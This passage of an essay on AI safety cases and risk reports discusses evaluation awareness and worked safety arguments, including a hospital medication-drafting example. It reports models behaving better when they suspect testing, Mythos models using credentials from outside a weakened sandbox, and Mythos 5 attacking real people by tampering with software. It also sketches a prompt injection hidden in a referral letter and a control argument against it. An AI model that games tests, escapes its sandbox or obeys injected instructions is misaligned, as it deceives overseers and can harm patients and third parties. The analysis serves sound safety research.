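Both developers' arguments depend on how models behave in tests, and a model may behave differently if it suspects it is being tested. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, tested a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2. The institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases.

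An invented example shows how much this could weaken the evidence. Suppose a dangerous model would misbehave in 40% of the test scenarios that it did not recognise as tests. If it recognised none of them, evaluators could use the earlier formula for clean tests to rule out such a model with 99% confidence after ten clean scenarios. Now suppose it recognises 96% of the scenarios as tests and behaves well in all of those. It will then misbehave in only 0.4 × 0.04 = 1.6% of scenarios, so the evaluators need 286 clean ones for the same confidence, and no number would be enough if it recognised every test.

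The example probably overstates the problem, because a model can suspect a test without changing what it does. Anthropic tries to distinguish the two cases by examining a model's internal activity. LessWrong user cheema (2026) reports in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that an automated judge linked awareness of a test to a specific choice the model made in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2 and 36% for Opus 5.5. According to cheema, Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how this awareness changed the model's behaviour or whether it made the model look safer. Without such an estimate, readers cannot tell how much to discount the results.

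*Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026) describes tests in which Anthropic deliberately weakened the isolated environment around a model. The older Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside that environment in 39% of scenarios, and Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1%. The fall could be due to better training or to a greater tendency to recognise tests. *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (XenoSpectrum, 2026) describes a similar disagreement between Anthropic and the AI Security Institute over why newer models behaved better than Mythos 5.

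That disagreement followed an incident in July 2026, during one of the institute's cybersecurity tests. Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test, by tampering with software they relied on. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulations in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model often reasoned that its targets were simulated, and gave invalid reasons for thinking so. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people.

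Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when a model believes it is in a simulation. Good behaviour should count for less than it appears to when the model suspects a test. Anthropic's August report lists test awareness as a limitation but does not estimate how much it should reduce confidence in Claim 3.

### Risk reports or safety cases?

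Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research argued in *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases* (2025) that developers should not have to argue that they are safe. In a risk report, staff collect evidence about current and near-future dangers, including incidents and broken commitments, and may conclude that the risk is high, whereas in a safety case they must argue that it is low enough. Greenblatt worries mainly that employees would be pressured to conclude this whatever the evidence.

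Greenblatt also thinks that developers may be unable to make a convincing case that a powerful model poses very low risk. A developer might still go ahead, perhaps because it believes its competitors would be more dangerous. Its staff would then have to write a bad safety case or stop trying to write a serious one. An honest report of a high risk would be more useful to governments and the public than either.

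This is close to Haddon-Cave's reason for preferring a "risk case" after the Nimrod disaster, and Anthropic's reports partly support it. The company could raise its rating for misalignment without having to declare that an argument had failed. But the format did not remove the pressure to find low risk, or at least did not prevent mistakes in that direction. The February report treated a missing answer as a negative one and drew a confident conclusion from a limited survey.

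Defenders of safety cases can reply that developers have to make deployment decisions anyway, and that somebody should have to justify them. Evidence alone does not settle how much risk is too much. A change in a risk rating from "very low" to "low" and later to "moderate" has no definite consequence unless the company decided beforehand which rating would rule out deployment. A specific claim also gives critics something to refute. DeepMind's reviewers could identify the weak premise in its argument because DeepMind had stated that premise.

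A developer could combine the two formats. Its staff could report the risk without having to defend a conclusion, and whoever decides to deploy could then sign a short argument that the reported risk is acceptable. If the risk were too high, the argument would fail, but the report would still be complete. This would separate the people who measure the risk from those who benefit from accepting it, though it would not remove commercial pressure.

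### What US state laws require

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. When they release a new model, they must also publish a summary of their assessment of its catastrophic risks.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It will require frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, according to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026). A similar Illinois law takes effect at the same time. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026), describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028.

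A published framework describes how a developer intends to assess its models, but it is not an argument that a particular model is safe. The Illinois audits could go further, depending on what the auditors examine. If the auditors check only whether a developer followed its own framework, they will repeat a fault that Haddon-Cave found in audits of military safety cases.

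## Building the link for an AI system: a worked example

DeepMind's reviewers could not follow a path from hazards to the company's conclusion, and researchers have proposed several ways to build one. *Safety Cases: How to Justify the Safety of Advanced AI Systems* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sets out six steps for ruling out catastrophes. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) shows how to argue that a model cannot give dangerous help with cyberattacks. Habli and colleagues propose the BIG argument, short for "balanced, integrated and grounded". Feakins and colleagues sketch an argument in GSN that runs from a model's development to monitoring after release.

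### Four proposals

| Proposal | What it takes from risk assessment | Top claim |
|---|---|---|
| Clymer and colleagues | A list of unacceptable outcomes and a breakdown modelled on FMEA | The chance of a catastrophe in a set period is below a limit, such as 0.1% |
| Goemans and colleagues | Risk models, each with an attacker, a method and a target | The model poses no unacceptable cyber risk |
| Habli and colleagues | Hazardous scenarios and the safety requirements they lead to | The system is sufficiently safe throughout its life, and its benefits and risks fall fairly on those affected |
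| Feakins and colleagues | Hazardous events, residual risk and ALARP | The model does not lead to a catastrophe in its context of use |

Clymer and colleagues start from outcomes that nobody will accept, much as STPA starts from losses:

1. Define the whole system, including its staff and supporting software, and the setting in which it will run.
2. Break "no catastrophe" down into specific outcomes to rule out, such as a model copying itself off the company's servers.
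3. Justify assumptions about the setting, for example that outsiders cannot steal the model.
4. Divide the system into subsystems, such as one copy of the model and the program that monitors it.
5. Assess the risk that a subsystem causes one of the outcomes alone.
6. Assess the risk that several subsystems cause one together.

The obvious calculation for step 5 treats the subsystems as independent. If each of 1,000 copies had a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, the total risk would be 1 − 0.9999^1000, or about 9.5%. Clymer and colleagues object that developers would react to a failed attempt. Suppose they would shut down every copy after catching one. A catastrophe then requires that at least one copy makes an attempt, and that an attempt succeeds before the developers catch any:

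risk = P(any attempt) × P(success) ÷ [P(success) + P(caught)]

As an invented example, suppose there is a 5% chance that the model ever makes an attempt, and that each attempt succeeds 1% of the time and gets caught 49% of the time. The other half fail unnoticed, so the model can try again. The risk is 0.05 × 0.01 ÷ 0.50 = 0.001, or 0.1%. This calculation still treats the attempts as independent, but a model that fails unnoticed may learn from the failure. Clymer and colleagues suggest allowing for this by giving the model practice attempts before measuring how often it succeeds.

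Goemans and colleagues work from a risk model down to test results. In their main example, a person with technical skills but no hacking expertise uses an AI model to find and exploit flaws in critical national infrastructure. Evaluators cannot test that directly, so they use hacking puzzles as proxy tasks. The developer then claims that the model cannot raise such a person to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice. The developer separately claims that the puzzles predict real ability and that the evaluators drew out everything the model could do.

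Developers need to test at least the "easiest" risk models, on the reasoning that an AI model that cannot help with basic attacks probably cannot help with harder ones. This reasoning is a weak point, because AI models sometimes fail tasks that people find easy and solve ones that people find hard.

Habli and colleagues start from the system in which someone uses the model, so their proposal covers everyday harms as well as the catastrophes central to the dispute over scope. In one example, a satellite detects wildfires and alerts the emergency services. One hazard is that the services miss a fire, so the system is required to locate fires to within 200 metres, report them within three hours of their start and detect 95% of the fires in the satellite's images. This is the clearest path from a hazard to measurable requirements in the four proposals, although the example does not show how the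 95% follows from a tolerable amount of harm.

For the sepsis treatment described earlier, Habli and colleagues report that the original model recommended sudden changes in the dose of a blood-pressure drug in 35% of cases, while clinicians made such changes in 3%. After the developers retrained the model with a penalty for such changes, its rate fell to 8%. A reviewer would still need a limit to decide whether 8% is low enough.

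The argument by Feakins and colleagues covers more of a model's life. For two hazardous events, deceptive alignment and output that helps with CBRN weapons, they claim that controls are sufficient during development, at deployment and afterwards. The controls on weapons information include filtering the training data, checking users' identities and monitoring the model's output. Their diagram has "X%" in place of results, and no requirement for how large X must be. They describe deriving safety requirements as one of the biggest challenges for advanced AI, because the field lacks the established standards other industries use.

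Goemans and colleagues state their risk limit in words because, they argue, linking test scores to a numerical limit would suggest a precision that nobody can yet achieve. This is honest, but two reviewers could agree on every score and still disagree about whether the risk is "unacceptable".

The proposals also handle missing hazards differently. Habli and colleagues require a separate argument about how analysts generated, reviewed and updated the list of scenarios. Goemans and colleagues suggest outside reviews, perhaps with STPA or FMEA, to support the claim that the breakdown of risks is adequate. They also propose monitoring for new kinds of cyberattack after release, because nobody can list these in advance. Feakins and colleagues point out that the Goemans template attaches evidence directly to the claim about new attacks, with no argument in between.

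Vague limits are common in this literature. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 112 studies and found that many did not define what counted as acceptable. At most a tenth linked their claims to monitoring of the system in use. The paper's reusable templates require writers to state any thresholds, the quality of the evidence and the events that trigger a review.

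One of these templates is for arguing that a new system is no worse than the old one when nobody knows the right answers. Lee and colleagues tried it on a government system in which an AI model replaces one of two people who score bids for contracts. In 200 synthetic cases, the AI–human pairs were inconsistent 2.8% of the time and the human pairs 3.0%. But two reviewers can agree because they made the same mistake, which matters a great deal when the second is there to catch the first one's errors.

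### A hazard log for medication orders

The hospital and figures in this example are invented. A language model drafts 200,000 medication orders a year. It reads the patient's record and the doctor's notes, then proposes a drug, a dose and a schedule. A doctor checks and signs each order, and a pharmacist checks it again before dispensing the drug.

The boundary includes the record, the model and its instructions, the prescribing software, the doctor and the pharmacist. It ends when the drug leaves the pharmacy. The analysts also record two outside influences: the supplier can update the model, and ward staff decide what to do when a patient needs a drug before anyone has written an order. Habli and colleagues describe a study of intensive care in which the official procedure required a written prescription first, but emergencies sometimes left no time for one. Analysts who read only the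 procedure would not see that new software could stop staff from giving a drug before the prescription is written.

The manufacturer would keep the hazard log under DCB0129, the English standard for health software. Three of its rows might look like this.

| Reference | Hazardous event | Causes | Controls | Safety requirement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MED-01 | The pharmacy dispenses ten times the intended dose | The model misplaces a decimal point; the record contains the wrong weight | Doctor's and pharmacist's checks | On average, at most one such overdose leaves the pharmacy each year |
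| MED-02 | The pharmacy dispenses a drug to which the patient is allergic | The allergy appears only in an old letter, and the model overlooks it | The prescribing software compares each order with the allergy list | Staff must confirm the list with the patient or family on admission, and the software must block any match |
| MED-03 | An urgent drug arrives late | The software will not release a drug without a completed order; the model is offline | Staff can write an order by hand | Staff must be able to order an urgent drug within two minutes without the model |

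The control for MED-02 does not address the cause given beside it, because an allergy mentioned only in a letter is not on the list. The requirement therefore includes asking the patient about allergies.

### From one overdose a year to 29,956 tests

The target for MED-01 limits how many tenfold errors leave the pharmacy, but the engineers need a limit on how many the model makes. Suppose the doctor and the pharmacist each independently miss 10% of these errors. Then 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of them get past both. If the model makes the error in a share p of its drafts, the target requires 200,000 × p × 0.01 ≤ 1, so p can be at most 0.0005, or one draft in 2,000. By the earlier formula for clean tests, the engineers need 5,990 test orders without a tenfold error to show this with 95% confidence.

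The two checks are probably not independent. Both people see the same screen and the same recorded weight, and both get used to a model that is nearly always right. A dose ten times too high for a baby may look normal to anyone who mainly treats adults. Suppose each person still misses 10% of the errors, but 5% get past both. The model's limit then falls to 0.0001, and the number of clean tests needed rises to 29,956.

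| In a year that just meets the target | Independent checks | Shared blind spots |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts with a tenfold error | 100 | 20 |
| Caught by the doctor | 90 | 18 |
| Caught by the pharmacist | 9 | 1 |
| Dispensed | 1 | 1 |
| Highest error rate allowed for the model | 0.0005 | 0.0001 |
| Clean tests for 95% confidence | 5,990 | 29,956 |

If the pharmacist and the doctor share blind spots, the pharmacist catches only half of the errors the doctor misses. If the hospital assumed their checks were independent and accepted a model with an error rate of 0.0005, five overdoses a year would leave the pharmacy instead of one.

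The hospital could measure this overlap by planting 200 tenfold errors in a copy of the prescribing system, with no real patients, and counting how many pass both checks. If ten do, the best estimate is 5%, but the true figure could plausibly be from 2% to 9%, so a larger trial would be worthwhile.

Published figures give only a rough guide. *For the record*, a review of software that turns speech into clinical notes, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%. About an eighth remained, which is close to the 10% assumed here. But notes differ from medication orders, and the figure does not show how much a second check would add. Even at one minute per order, the doctors alone would also spend more than 3,300 hours a year checking, so they would be under pressure to check faster.

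The test orders have to resemble the ones the model will draft. *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (2025) describes a test of a language model that reviews patients' medicines. The researchers used prescribing safety indicators to find complex patients with possible problems, then added 100 patients without those warning signs to estimate performance in the wider population. Including both kinds of patient is useful because difficult cases reveal more errors, while ordinary ones make up much of the workload. By the same formula, 100 cases without an error can rule out only error rates above about 3%, which is 300 times the hospital's limit.

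At 200,000 orders a year, the hospital could collect 29,956 realistic tests in about eight weeks. Doctors would write orders as before while the model drafted its own in the background, and a program would flag any large difference in dose for a pharmacist to check. If one tenfold error appeared, the engineers would need about 47,400 tests in total, with no second error, to reach the same confidence. If they corrected the model instead, they would have to start again with new orders. Eight weeks of summer tests would also be weak evidence about winter, when the hospital treats different illnesses.

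### The argument and its weak points

The safety case for the drafting system might look like this:

- Claim 1: With this version of the model and both checks in place, the drafting system is acceptably safe for this hospital's patients.
  - Claim 2: The hazard log includes every credible hazardous event up to dispensing.
    - Evidence: an STPA and an FMEA by separate teams; past medication incidents; observation of the wards.
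  - Claim 3: On average, at most one tenfold overdose a year leaves the pharmacy (MED-01), and the risk is ALARP.
    - Argument: multiply the number of orders by the model's error rate and the share of errors that both checks miss. 200,000 × 0.0001 × 0.05 = 1.
    - Claim 3.1: The model makes a tenfold error in at most 1 draft in 10,000.
      - Evidence: 29,956 clean tests.
    - Claim 3.2: The two checks together miss at most 5% of these errors.
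      - Evidence: the trial with planted errors.
    - Claim 3.3: The tests resemble the orders the model will draft.
      - Evidence: a comparison by drug, ward, season and patient's age.
    - Claim 3.4: Reducing the risk further would cost grossly more than it is worth.
      - Evidence: none yet.
  - Claim 4: The allergy controls meet their requirement (MED-02).
    - Evidence: tests with known allergies; an audit of admission records.
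  - Claim 5: Staff can order urgent drugs without the model (MED-03).
    - Evidence: timed drills with the model switched off.
  - Claim 6: No control makes another hazard unacceptable.
    - Evidence: waiting times for urgent drugs before and after launch.

Claim 3.4 fails. The hospital could set a maximum dose for each drug according to the patient's weight, and have the prescribing software block anything higher. This would cost little, so the hospital cannot claim that the risk is ALARP without it. If the limit stopped four out of five of the overdoses that pass both checks, the average would fall to one every five years. The limit would work less well when the recorded weight is wrong, because that error affects the limit too. Some patients need unusually high doses, so doctors need a way to override the limit, and a hurried doctor may override it by mistake.

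Reviewers could raise several defeaters against the rest of Claim 3.

| Defeater | Claim in doubt | Possible response |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers used some of the test orders to improve the model's instructions | 3.1 | Repeat the tests with new orders |
| Staff knew that the trial contained planted errors | 3.2 | Mix a few errors into routine training without warning |
| The tests included few orders for children | 3.3 | Test those orders separately, or exclude the children's ward |
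| The test records were tidier than live ones | 3.3 | Use drafts made from live records |

Test material is often too tidy. *RxSafeBench* (2025), which tests how safely language models handle medicines in simulated consultations, lists more realistic scenarios among the advances needed before clinical use. The second defeater resembles the problem of models that suspect they are being tested, since a pharmacist who knows that errors are coming will look harder than usual.

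The hospital also decides in advance which events will reopen the safety case:

- The supplier changes the model, or the hospital changes its instructions.
- A new ward or group of patients starts to use the system.
- Staff catch ten or more tenfold errors in three months. At the claimed rates, the chance of this is about 2%.
- Four or more tenfold overdoses leave the pharmacy in a year, which also has about a 2% chance.
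- More than 5% of planted errors pass both checks in a repeat trial.

If staff catch fewer errors, the model may have improved, or they may have stopped noticing its mistakes. The repeat trials help distinguish the two. For updates, Lee and colleagues suggest arguing that the new version does no worse than the old one on safety tests. A short test cannot show this when errors are so rare. In 1,000 orders, a model at the limit would make 0.1 tenfold errors on average and a model with twice that error rate would make 0.2, so both would usually make none.

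### When the overdose is deliberate

Now suppose someone wants to poison a patient and hides an instruction to the model in a referral letter. The model reads the letter along with the rest of the record and drafts a tenfold dose. The hazardous event is the same as in MED-01, but only some of the steps still work.

| Step | Does it still work? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Set the boundary | Yes, but it is wider | Anyone who can add text to a record now matters |
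| Describe the event | Yes | The entry needs an attacker, a method and a target |
| Judge severity | Partly | One method could harm many patients |
| Estimate likelihood | No | There is no base rate for attempts |
| Set an error rate for the model | No | The calculation needs a likelihood |
| Require design measures | Yes | A maximum dose blocks an overdose whatever its cause |
| Run clean tests | No | No test sample represents future attacks |
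| Look for defeaters | Yes | Outsiders can still search for ways past the controls |
| Set triggers for review | Yes, but they are stricter | One confirmed attack is enough |

The hospital knows how many orders it processes and can measure how often the model makes a mistake, but it has no base rate for poisoning attempts. Ten years without an attempt would offer little reassurance, because the model creates a new method of poisoning, and one news story about it could change the number of attempts overnight.

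Testing does not fill this gap. A red team, a group the hospital pays to attack the system, might try 5,990 hidden instructions and see every one fail. Even then, the engineers could not conclude that fewer than 1 in 2,000 future attacks would succeed. The formula applies only if the tests are a fair sample of those attacks, but attackers will adapt to whatever blocks them.

Clymer and colleagues therefore ask instead for a claim that the red team is good enough at finding attacks compared with the people who would carry them out. This claim is hard to support because users may together put far more effort into attacks than the testers did. Goemans and colleagues note that volunteers in human trials may not share the motives or constraints of real attackers.

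Even the 5% figure for the two checks stops being reliable, because it was an average over all drugs. Suppose the doctor and pharmacist together miss half of tenfold overdoses of one particular drug. Accidental errors with that drug may be too rare to affect the average much, but an informed attacker would choose it every time, and the checks would then miss overdoses at ten times the claimed rate.

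The cyber template does not help either. Its central claim is that the model lacks a dangerous skill, and any model that can draft a dose can draft a large one. The hospital needs what Clymer and colleagues call a control argument, in which the model could cause harm but the measures around it prevent this. One claim might be:

> Even if an attacker can make the model draft any dose, the prescribing software blocks every dose above the limit for the patient's recorded weight. Nothing the model reads or writes can change that weight or the limit.

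Engineers can check this by inspecting the software and trying to exceed the limit. Like HSE's procedure for unknown likelihoods, the claim assumes that the event will happen. But it does not cover a harmful dose below the limit, the wrong drug, or a doctor who overrides the block. It also does not give the number of overdoses a year, so the hospital has to describe the residual risk in words, and whoever accepts that risk cannot compare it with the target of one a year.

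A quick response could limit the damage even though nobody knows how many attacks to expect. Suppose the hospital stops the model from reading outside letters as soon as it catches one attack. If the two checks together miss 5% of attacks, the formula from Clymer and colleagues gives a 5% chance that an attack succeeds before the hospital catches one, however many attempts there are. For the drug in the blind spot, the chance is 50%.

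This works only if staff recognise an attack. A doctor who finds a dose ten times too high will probably assume that the model made a mistake, correct the dose and move on, leaving the letter in the record. The hospital therefore also needs to require someone to check what the model had read whenever staff catch a tenfold error. At the claimed rate, there would be about 19 such errors a year, few enough to investigate properly.

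The developer of a general-purpose model has fewer of these options. The hospital can set a maximum dose in milligrams and block anything above it, but no comparable measurement separates harmless answers about chemistry from dangerous ones. The developer may also never learn of an attack, in which case it can't respond quickly.
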